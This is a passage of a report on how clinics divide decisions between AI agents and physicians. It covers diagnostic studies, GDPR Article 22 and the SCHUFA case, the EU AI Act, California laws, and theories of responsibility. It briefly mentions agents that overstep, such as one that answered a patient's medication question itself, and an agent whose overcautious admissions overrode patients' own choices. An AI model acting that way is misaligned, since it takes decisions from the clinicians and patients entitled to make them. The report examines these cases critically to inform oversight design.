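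The AI agreed with the doctor in 140 of 176 cases (79.55%). It did best on a common disorder in which changing head position causes brief vertigo, agreeing in 43 of 44 cases. For persistent dizziness that no single test can confirm, it agreed in 19 of 28. The overall agreement is respectable, given that the AI had only the patient's history while the doctor could also examine the patient and order tests. But it might not be enough for the patients whose cases they disagreed on, since a later review of the errors found that the AI had missed some conditions needing prompt treatment.

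Lu and colleagues left 30 of the 206 enrolled patients out of the analysis, 14 of them because the doctor hadn't reached a firm diagnosis to compare against. A clinic would most want the AI to report uncertainty in those 14 cases, but the AI's instructions required a definite conclusion, so the study doesn't test escalation.

The other 16 exclusions were for operational reasons. Five records were lost to technical problems, and in 11 cases someone had entered conversations with more than one patient into the same session. Excluding those 11 makes sense when measuring diagnosis, but in everyday use the same mistake would put one patient's symptoms in another patient's history. Matching records to patients is a job for software, which could block a new interview until the nurse had closed the previous one.

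### Holding back advice until a physician approves it

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) proposes a stricter separation between gathering information and giving advice. It describes g-AMIE, a guardrailed version of Google's conversational diagnostic system AMIE, which interviews the patient but may not give individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a management plan for that person. A primary care physician then reviews the case, makes any necessary edits and explicitly authorises what the patient will be told.

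The arrangement draws on how physicians supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which varies widely from place to place and has no standard protocol. The physician reviews each case after the interview, so she doesn't have to attend the interview itself. She could review six cases between two appointments while the patients wait for their answers.

This boundary is harder to enforce than most of the limits in the renewal clinic. That clinic could stop its agent from answering patients by removing its ability to send messages. g-AMIE needs to send messages to do its job, so the boundary has to limit what they say. "This drug can cause a cough" is general information, while "your cough comes from this drug" is a diagnosis, and a worried patient may hear little difference. A question can also suggest a diagnosis to a patient, for example if she mentions weight loss and is then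 asked about bowel cancer in her family.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* treats reliably avoiding individualised advice as the most crucial requirement for the system during the interview. A clinic could add a separate check on each outgoing message, much as SSPEC does, though that check would also miss some individualised advice. The clinic would also need an exception for emergencies, because telling a patient who describes a swelling throat to call an ambulance is individualised advice that can't wait for the physician to finish with someone else.

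Later work has mostly extended what such systems can do. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of AMIE that looks up current medical literature during a conversation. Better sources might improve the plan the physician receives, but the physician still has to approve it.

At least one product on the market divides authority differently. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta describes UpDoc, which gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2025. A clinician first sets the targets and limits. The system can then advise the patient within them, withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

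UpDoc resembles the signed protocol for Dr Koch's simplest renewals. The physician approves a range of doses once instead of approving each dose. This suits insulin because patients may need to adjust their dose before anyone could review a message. It works much less well for a new symptom, because nobody can set numerical limits before the cause is known.

### Better diagnoses without clearly better outcomes

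The studies so far measured time, satisfaction, agreement or the quality of a document. None followed patients to see whether dividing the work improved their health. A 2026 trial in Kenya did look at treatment failure and, according to Gupta's article in Hindustan Times, found that AI support improved diagnoses but didn't significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

Several things could explain the gap. A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment and the patient can get, afford and take the drug. Clinicians may also disregard good advice. In the reviewed primary care alerts described earlier, they fully followed the model's advice only about a fifth of the time. Many illnesses in primary care also clear up whatever the doctor does, which leaves few failures to prevent. The trial could therefore have missed a small benefit.

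Gupta's explanation is that illnesses coexist, drugs interact and patients value different outcomes. If he is right, improving only the diagnostic step will often help patients less than hoped, and a clinic should be wary of judging an agent by that step alone. The man who sings in a choir, for example, needed someone to link his cough to lisinopril and to talk with him about whether he could live with the cough.

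Ferber and colleagues mention a similar arrangement already in use, an assistant built by OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health. It makes suggestions to physicians during primary care visits but doesn't act on its own, so its suggestions affect care only if the physician, who may be busy or unconvinced, acts on them.

### When the physician may be the weaker judge

All of these arrangements assume that a clinician's involvement makes the decision better, or at least no worse. That assumption is less safe if the agent is more accurate than the clinician.

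Ferber and colleagues built MIRA, an agent that worked through emergency cases in a simulated record system. The cases came from the records of a Boston hospital and covered eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs, scheduled operations and arranged admissions, all without a physician's approval.

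MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly. Four board-certified physicians working on the same cases were right 78.1% of the time, and a group of six with mixed experience was right 71.1% of the time. No group of physicians worked with MIRA, so the study doesn't show that dividing the work would have lowered its accuracy.

The published figures do allow an estimate of what a reviewing physician could have added. MIRA was right in 273 cases and the board-certified physicians in 243. The test comparing them uses only the cases in which exactly one side was right, and its p-value (0.000287) fits a split of 48 such cases for MIRA and 18 for the physicians. Both sides were then right in 225 cases and wrong in 20. If one of these physicians had reviewed MIRA's diagnoses:

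- by insisting on her own view every time, she would have got 243 right (78.1%)
- by accepting MIRA's view every time, she would have got 273 right (87.8%)
- by always knowing which of them was right, she would have got 291 right (93.6%)

To improve on MIRA, the physician would have to correct more of the 18 cases it got wrong than she made wrong among the 48 it got right. If she corrected nine, for example, she could introduce at most eight errors. This would be hard, because MIRA was right in nearly three-quarters of these disagreements and nothing on the screen would have shown her which ones. She could gain almost six percentage points at most, and only if she reviewed the cases before signing.

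This calculation uses the diagnoses physicians made alone. A physician who had seen MIRA's reasoning might have corrected a wrong diagnosis in some of the 48 cases, or abandoned a correct one in some of the 18. The experiments in the last section found both effects.

The comparison may also have disadvantaged the physicians. Like MIRA, they had to choose from 246 blood tests listed individually, with no ready-made panels. Selecting 30 tests one at a time is tedious for a person but not for a program. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests that the hospital had originally run, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. The physicians might have ordered more tests and diagnosed better with the panels they were used to.

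Ferber and colleagues also suggest reading MIRA's results as a possible upper bound, because the simulated patient was more coherent than a frightened person in an emergency department and the language model might have seen some of the records during training. In addition, every case had enough information in the record to support one of the eight diagnoses, while many people who come to a real emergency department have none of them.

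Accuracy doesn't settle who should decide, either. In a separate experiment, a modified version of MIRA chose whether to admit patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. It never sent home anyone who needed admission, but it admitted 6 of the 20 patients with pulmonary embolism who could have gone home, and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia. How cautious to be is partly the patient's choice, and an agent that is always cautious makes that choice for them. Some patients would gladly spend a night in hospital to be safe, while others have children at home or couldn't pay the bill.

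Ferber and colleagues don't recommend letting MIRA work alone. They expect hospitals to start with narrow, high-volume tasks under physician review, such as listing the medicines a patient takes at home. MIRA found 95.2% of the medicines on the hospital's own list, and 99.6% of those it listed were correct. It missed about one medicine in 20, so most of its errors were omissions. A pharmacist such as Lind would catch an invented drug quickly, but she would have to go back to the patient or the notes to find a missing one.

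Hindustan Times reports a pooled analysis of 52 studies in which access to AI raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points. But most teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse.

The first result supports giving clinicians AI, and the second is a reason not to assume that two judges are better than one. But outperforming both the clinician alone and the AI alone is a hard test. A team that raised a clinician's score from 70% to 85% would fail it if the AI alone scored 86%, even though the clinician's patients were much better off. A pooled figure is also weak evidence about dividing a workflow into steps. If a physician and an AI both diagnose the same patient, one has to defer when they disagree, but if the AI takes the history and the physician does the examination, each can supply something the other lacks.

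A hospital should still take the possible loss of accuracy seriously. If its agent really were more accurate than its physicians at some diagnosis, requiring a physician's approval could harm patients by causing more wrong diagnoses. The hospital might accept that harm because someone has to hear objections and answer for the result, or reduce it by requiring physicians to give a reason when they overrule the agent. Either way, it would need to compare the agent's proposals with the physicians' final decisions to know how many more diagnoses were wrong.

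### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compared the same agent with and without an explicit role table. SSPEC's patients were more satisfied, but the voice, the prompt answers or the nurse's interventions could have been the reason. The rule that only a nurse could give medication advice may have prevented harm during the pre-procedure calls, but Kini and colleagues had no calls without the rule for comparison. El Arab and colleagues found no comparison of alternative accountability arrangements in any of the 28 reports. PreA's groups with and without staff support came closest, but they differed in how much help patients got, not in how much authority the specialists had.

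The study would compare two sets of clinics with the same model, tools and access to records. One set would have a role table like the one for renewals, while the other would have the usual general instruction that the agent assists and clinicians decide. Researchers would count unauthorized actions, cases that should have reached a person but didn't, corrections, and harms to patients.

Researchers would also have to count all the work. El Arab and colleagues want studies to measure a task from its start until someone has verified that it is finished, including time spent checking, correcting and chasing unresolved cases. A role table could easily reduce errors while adding an hour to the nurse's day. After each error, the researchers could ask staff separately who was supposed to have caught it and check whether their answers match.

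Such a study would need to be large. Suppose that nurses miss 15% of risky answers without a table, as in the SSPEC trial, and 5% with one. The researchers would need about 140 risky answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the 40 risky answers that reviewers found in the SSPEC trial came from all 1,080 patients who used the chatbot, each group would need nearly 3,800 patients. The true number would be higher, because nurses who had used the table would remember it when working without it, so the researchers would have to randomise whole clinics.

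## Which decisions do laws and official guidance reserve for a person?

Lawmakers have set rules without first having a trial that compares clinics with and without a role table. Some have banned software from making certain decisions alone, and others require a particular kind of professional to decide. The EU's AI Act mostly requires that a capable person be able to monitor the system and overrule it. A few authorities let software decide by itself within set limits. A doctor who signs an agent's drafts without properly reviewing them would comply with some of these rules and break others.

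### Article 22 and decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is binding and already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The UK has replaced its version of the article with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

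This right applies even if the person does not claim it. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated Article 22 as a prohibition with three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case, the person must at least be able to give their view, challenge the decision and get a human to intervene.

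The exceptions are narrower for health data. Software alone may make a decision based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and safeguards are required in both cases. A European clinic that let an agent refuse renewals based on patients' records couldn't rely on its contract with the patients alone.

Having a person click at the end of an automated process is not enough to avoid the prohibition in Article 22, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The guidelines call for meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as happening "without human intervention",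 which, read literally, would let one click take a decision outside Article 22. The guidelines are advisory, though courts and regulators take them seriously. In the SCHUFA judgment, which is binding, the court dealt with the problem without considering how carefully the person at the end had looked.

### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and erase what was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

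A German court then asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU went through three conditions:

1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. The court applied this test to the making of the score, which was automatic, and not to what happened at the bank.
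3. The decision has to have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so this condition was met too.

The second step made the loan officer irrelevant. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that people at the banks could be involved without changing the result, because they followed the scores in almost every decision.

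The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. Someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA wouldn't have had to give OQ this information because it wouldn't have made the decision, and the bank generally didn't have the information to give. The loan officers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed in the United States were in much the same position as the bank.

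The judgment didn't ban credit scores, but the German court still had to examine whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. It had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU also didn't say what percentage of refusals would show that a bank "draws strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and only as advice at another.

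### Is an agent's draft a decision too?

Suppose a clinic in Hamburg has an agent that reads each patient's record and automatically recommends renewing, changing or refusing a prescription. Losing a blood-pressure drug would probably affect a patient significantly. On the court's reasoning, much depends on how the doctor uses the recommendation. If she refuses 97 of every 100 prescriptions that the agent recommends refusing, she is acting much like SCHUFA's customers. Calling the recommendation "preparatory" wouldn't help the clinic, because the court rejected that description of the score.

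The finding in SCHUFA concerned people with low scores, so the clinic would have to count how often the doctor follows the agent's recommendations to refuse. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests and recommends refusing 40. The doctor renews the other 960, as recommended, but refuses only 10 of the 40. She has agreed with the agent in 97% of all cases, but in only 25% of those where it recommended refusal.

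Even a very high figure wouldn't prove that a doctor relied on the agent. She might refuse nearly all the patients it flags because she examined each case and came to the same view. The judgment concerns reliance, but it contains no test for distinguishing reliance from agreement. The blind audit by a second doctor, described earlier, could give the clinic some evidence of whether she relied on the agent.

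A clinic that runs its own agent also differs from SCHUFA's customers because it both produces the recommendation and makes the final decision. It can't tell a patient that another company holds the explanation, so the court's concern about a gap in protection applies less. A company that sends recommendations to hundreds of clinics and keeps its method secret is closer to SCHUFA. But SCHUFA was a "controller", meaning that it decided why and how to use people's data, whereas many suppliers of agents only handle data on a clinic's instructions. The judgment therefore doesn't make every draft a decision, but it does make it risky to assume that a draft never is one.

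If a draft did count, the patient could ask for the logic behind it. The clinic could print out a rule that its software applied, but it would have more trouble explaining an agent's draft, because the reasons an agent gives are only more output. This is a good reason to keep the grounds for refusal in fixed software.

### Capable overseers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is also binding law, but its main rules on human oversight don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), those that triage emergency patients, and many medical devices that contain AI.

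The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. The maker has to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
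- interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop

The organisation using the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system appears to present a risk, and keep the logs under the organisation's control for at least six months. The organisation must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them in fields the Act lists, such as credit.

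For Dr Koch, authority would mean being able to refuse a draft without asking the manager who wants the backlog cleared. Support presumably includes enough time, although the article gives no figures. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it fulfils the duty. A chart that puts Dr Koch in charge of renewals is not evidence that anyone trained her to spot an omission.

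These articles reserve few decisions for a person. The overseer must be able to reverse an output, but in general nobody has to approve it first. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. The Act is less strict about prescriptions and leaves medical law to determine who may prescribe.

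The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and sets these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and emergency triage.
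- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** for high-risk systems that are already on the market before their start date and are meant for public authorities.

Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private hospital could install a triage agent in November 2027 and remain exempt for years. But suppliers often replace the model behind an agent, and people will probably argue about whether a new model is a significant change.

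The same regulation softened organisations' more general duty to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it. The stricter requirement to assign oversight of high-risk systems to trained people remains, but it doesn't apply until the dates above. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### Who may deny care in California

California has a more direct rule for health insurers. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The law took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers health plans and disability insurers, and appears to apply to reviews before, during and after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB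 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

The law also restricts the tools themselves. According to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, an AI tool may not "deny, delay or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. It also may not base a determination solely on group data, so a prediction that similar patients usually leave rehabilitation after 16 days wouldn't be enough.

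This rule applies only to decisions to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer can let software approve a scan. The rule also doesn't seem to cover refusals made because the plan excludes a treatment altogether. But if an agent moved expensive requests to the back of the queue because they looked medically doubtful, it could break the law by delaying care, even if it refused nothing.

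The Cigna doctors who signed denials in 2022, before this law existed, had medical licences, so a licence check would have found nothing wrong. But SB 1120 also requires the professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. A regulator would need the timing records to detect such a quick review, because the letter would carry the same name however long the doctor spent.

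### Independent judgment in California's clinics

California extended the idea from insurers to clinics with AB 1979, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979*. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the April version of the bill, which differed from the final one. That version would have required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a decision support system, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on such output.

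The California Hospital Association objected in its *AB 1979 Oppose Unless Amended Assembly Floor Alert* that this created an "accountability mismatch" by making the institution legally responsible for something that only the individual practitioner could do or fail to do. By July the wording had changed. According to the Medical Board of California's analysis of that version, a clinic must take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment.

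The hospitals' objection was reasonable, because a clinic can't make Dr Koch think. It can control her schedule, what her screen shows her and whether anyone holds a refusal against her, and the later wording fits those responsibilities better. However, the duty now covers only her opportunity to judge. The clinic would probably have met it if she had an hour and the full record but signed without looking. If the clinic gave her 34 seconds for each renewal, a lawyer could argue that she no longer had the ability to judge.

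The other half of the law is stricter. According to the bill's digest, published by CalMatters, it bans using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law requires a licensed person to perform. The ban appears to cover the earlier example of thinning review, in which a manager let the agent's account sign every renewal that passed the checks. It is less clear whether an agent acts "independently" when a doctor approves its orders 20 at a time. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so these duties will probably begin in 2027 unless the text sets another date.

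### Firing someone on the strength of a score

On the same day, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which covers decisions to discipline or fire employees. It is binding, but employers have until 1 July 2027 to prepare, according to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. (Another law-firm note on the same site gives 1 January 2027, but TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also reports the July date.)

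The law bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. Afterwards, the employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system and that a human corroborated the output, and provide a contact for questions.

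The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that she is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the report against her. A reviewer who had looked only at the timecards would have confirmed the report.

The law defines an automated decision system broadly, covering any score, classification or recommendation from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. An agent that ranked nurses by how fast they cleared their messages would probably qualify. The law explicitly excludes calculators.

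The second trigger covers cases that a ban on "sole" reliance would miss. If a manager clicks "approve" on a list of dismissals, her employer can claim that it didn't rely solely on the software, but it would have trouble denying that it relied primarily on it. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", however, so it's unclear exactly where the second trigger begins. An employer could avoid the extra duties by arguing that the score was only one of several factors.

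The check is also weaker than TechRadar suggests when it writes that the human has to provide their own evidence. The National Law Review quotes the law as allowing the reviewer to use the same data that produced the output, or other relevant information such as personnel files and witness interviews. Someone who only looked at the same misleading timecards again might therefore comply. An earlier version would have required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis from the California Legislature, which would have been harder to satisfy by reviewing the same data.

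The law is also narrow. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, would have covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. Under the law he signed, software can still reject a job applicant without these checks, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, apply.

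### Where authorities let software decide

In January 2026, by contrast, Utah and the company Doctronic announced an arrangement in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. Utah did this through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax particular rules for a company for a limited time. The permission is conditional and applies only to Doctronic.

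At launch, the system covered about 190 common drugs and excluded others, including those for pain and ADHD. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handled that class alone, and the system was supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians.

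The 250 reviews are a real but limited safeguard. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in 10,000. The doctors could also miss omissions, for the same reasons that any draft is hard to check. A renewal is one of the few times somebody asks a patient whether anything has changed, so the man with the tickle in his throat would have depended on the system to ask about a cough and recognise why it mattered.

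One argument for the arrangement is that late renewals also do harm. Another is that Utah has said openly that software makes these decisions, so anyone who thinks 250 reviews are too few can challenge that number. Critics have much less to challenge when a clinic's doctor signs 60 identical drafts in a row.

The Food and Drug Administration has cleared UpDoc, the insulin tool described earlier, so the company may market it, but clinicians don't have to use it. UpDoc works within limits that a clinician sets for each patient.

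With UpDoc, a clinician has therefore considered the particular patient, whereas Utah's renewal rules apply to everyone who takes a listed drug. The objection that no physician is involved is weaker against UpDoc, though somebody still has to notice when a patient's limits are out of date. In California, Doctronic's arrangement would probably break the ban on AI that independently performs licensed functions. It is less clear whether UpDoc's would, since its defenders could say that the clinician made the decision when she set the range.

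### Singapore's advice on checkpoints

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is advisory and carries no penalties, although laws still apply. It is the only official document here written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly.

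Organisations are supposed to define checkpoints where an agent must stop for human approval. The framework suggests placing them before high-stakes actions, such as a final decision in healthcare, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behaviour by the agent is another reason to stop it. Sending a message can also be irreversible, so the clinic whose agent answered the ibuprofen question would have needed a checkpoint before the agent replied.

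According to the framework, automation bias can weaken these approvals. The framework therefore recommends training approvers, presenting requests in a form they can easily understand, and auditing whether the oversight works. Few of the binding rules call for such audits as directly.

It also asks organisations to allocate responsibility before they deploy an agent. A clinic would decide what falls to its leaders, the team that set up the agent, whoever looks after security and the staff who use the agent. It would also agree with the model's developer and other suppliers on who does what, for example in contracts. The clinic can't pass everything on to the supplier, because a supplier can't know that Amadi now spends half of each day at the vaccination desk.

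### What a signature alone would satisfy

A nominal approver is someone who signs without really reviewing. The table shows how far such a signature would go under each approach.

| Approach | Example | Status | What triggers it | Would a nominal approver be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sole automation | GDPR Article 22 | Binding now | A decision by software alone with significant effects | On a literal reading, but not under the regulators' guidelines or where SCHUFA applies |
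| Ban sole automation, with a check on heavy reliance | SB 947 | Binding from July 2027 | Relying solely or primarily on a system to discipline or fire | No, someone has to corroborate the output |
| Require a qualified decision-maker | SB 1120 | Binding now | Denying, delaying or modifying care for medical necessity | No, but a licensed one would be hard to detect |
| Require a qualified decision-maker | AB 1979 | Binding, probably from January 2027 | AI performing a licensed function independently, or informing care | Possibly, if she had a real opportunity to judge |
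| Require capable oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Using a high-risk system | Not without training, authority and support; with them, possibly |
| Permit autonomy within a range | Doctronic, UpDoc | Conditions for particular products | A case inside the permitted range | Nobody has to approve each case |
| Advise checkpoints | Singapore's framework | Advice | High-stakes or irreversible actions | No, but there is no penalty |

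A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest kind of rule to evade if one click counts as human involvement. The SCHUFA judgment and California's second trigger both address this with a test of how much weight the output carried in the decision. That test is better, but an outsider needs the organisation's records to apply it.

When a decision requires a qualified person, a patient or a regulator can check that person's licence in minutes. The requirement also prevents the worst arrangements, such as an insurer letting a clerk or an agent reject an operation. But a licence is evidence that someone can decide well, not a guarantee that they will. The physicians in the trials of flawed advice were also qualified.

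The AI Act deals more directly with the conditions that make review possible. It would count against a hospital if the person overseeing its AI system had no training or couldn't overrule the system. If she had the training and authority but stopped paying attention, the hospital might still formally comply, because Articles 14 and 26 don't require it to measure how many errors she catches.

Letting a system act on its own within a set range avoids approval in name only, since nobody pretends to have read each case. However, how well this works depends on how well the range is chosen.

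None of these approaches limits how many cases one person may review in a day. The AI Act's "necessary support" comes closest. If Dr Koch worked in Europe with a high-risk system and had 90 minutes to do four hours of approvals, she could cite that phrase when asking for fewer cases or more time.

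## Who is accountable for a consequential decision?

Most of the rules in the last section concern who may make a decision. They are less clear about who has to explain it to the patient when it goes wrong, put it right and take the consequences. Medicine's usual answer is a named human, and the case for one has three premises:

1. Someone must be able to explain a consequential decision, correct it and bear its consequences.
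2. An agent can't do all of this.
3. If several parties share the responsibility, each can point to another, and often nobody answers.

The conclusion is that a clinic should name a person before the decision takes effect.

### How far the argument goes

The first premise is hard to dispute. If a clinic refuses a man's renewal and tells him his kidney result is too old, he can get a new test, but he can't do much with a bare refusal. Correction matters because a harmful process tends to continue until someone with authority stops it. Michigan's agency kept issuing automatic fraud findings for more than a year after judges began to overturn them. Bearing the consequences gives whoever decides a reason to be careful, and it shows the patient that the harm mattered to someone.

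An agent can generate reasons on request, and with the right permissions it could reverse an order. But it can't bear consequences in any ordinary sense, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. Switching it off prevents it from repeating a mistake but doesn't make anyone answer for the first one.

But a company can pay damages, and a hospital can lose its accreditation. So the first two premises show that some person or organisation has to answer for the decision, but not that Dr Koch must. The need to name a person comes from the third premise, which has the weakest evidence. In the SCHUFA case, the lender couldn't explain the refusal and the agency denied making the decision. The developers and hospitals that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues studied also tended to place responsibility with each other. These examples show how a decision can end up with no one answering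 for it, but not how often that happens.

Shared responsibility can also work well. In an operating theatre, the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each answer for their own part and know beforehand what it is. The third premise is about responsibility that nobody has divided up in advance. The argument therefore supports naming a person for each part of a workflow more strongly than it supports naming one person for everything.

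### When nobody could have predicted the mistake

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible. People normally hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, but the maker and operator of a machine that learns may be unable to, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

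He wrote long before today's agents, many of which don't keep learning once a clinic installs them. But they are still hard to predict. An agent might notice a new drug in one hospital letter and miss it in a very similar one, and nobody may ever discover why.

A clinic can often predict how many mistakes an agent will make even when it can't predict which ones. Suppose a clinic handles 10,000 renewals a year, 300 of them involve a letter with an important change, and the agent missed one such letter in 100 in tests. Dr Farah, the clinic's medical lead, knows the agent will probably fail about three patients next year, though he can't know which ones. He can accept that risk, add a check or leave the agent out, so it seems fair to hold him accountable for the choice.

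This reply covers only the kinds of failure that someone has measured. The measured error rate may no longer apply after the supplier changes the model, or when letters start to arrive in a new format. Even then, someone chose to keep using an agent whose error rate nobody knew.

Matthias's argument is also a stronger objection to blaming someone for a decision than to naming someone as accountable for it. Accountability doesn't require fault, so a hospital can explain a mistake, apologise and pay for the patient's care even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake. But it shouldn't discipline the doctor as though she could have foreseen it.

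### Blame without control

Hospitals may find someone to blame more easily than they find the right person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

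One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots then made serious mistakes in handling the aircraft. Elish argues that attention to those mistakes obscured how automation had shaped both the pilots' skills and the situation it suddenly left them to manage.

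Dr Koch would be in much the same position if her clinic gave her 90 minutes for approvals that take four hours. Her signature is on every order, so an investigator would probably start with her. A doctor who has plenty of time and the full record but signs without reading is in a different position, and calling her a crumple zone would only excuse her.

David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, wrote in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) that in many advisory systems of the time, the machine solved the problem while the person supplied data and accepted or rejected the solution. He warned that this person could be responsible for the outcome without having effective authority over it. Someone who can't tell when the machine is wrong gains little from being allowed to overrule it.

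An organisation can fix this mismatch by adding authority or removing responsibility. For example, the bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had to explain refusals they couldn't change. Their bank could let them reopen a file, or have the department that runs the underwriting system speak to the applicants. Either would be fairer than telling the bankers to explain the refusals better.

### What meaningful control would require

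Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reply to Matthias in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They had weapons and self-driving cars in mind, but their two conditions also apply to a clinic.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that people be able to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

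Dr Koch's approval of a renewal can fail both conditions. She renewed the usual dose for the man whose blood pressure was 108/64, although she would consider low pressure a reason to think about a smaller dose. She would have signed the same order if his pressure had been 128/80. The process fails the tracking condition, even though a doctor approved the result, because it didn't respond to a reason she accepts.

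A clinic can test for this by copying an old case, changing one important fact and running the copy through the whole process, including the doctor. If the change adds a cough and the outcome stays the same, someone can look for the step where that fact was lost. The copy should never reach a pharmacy.

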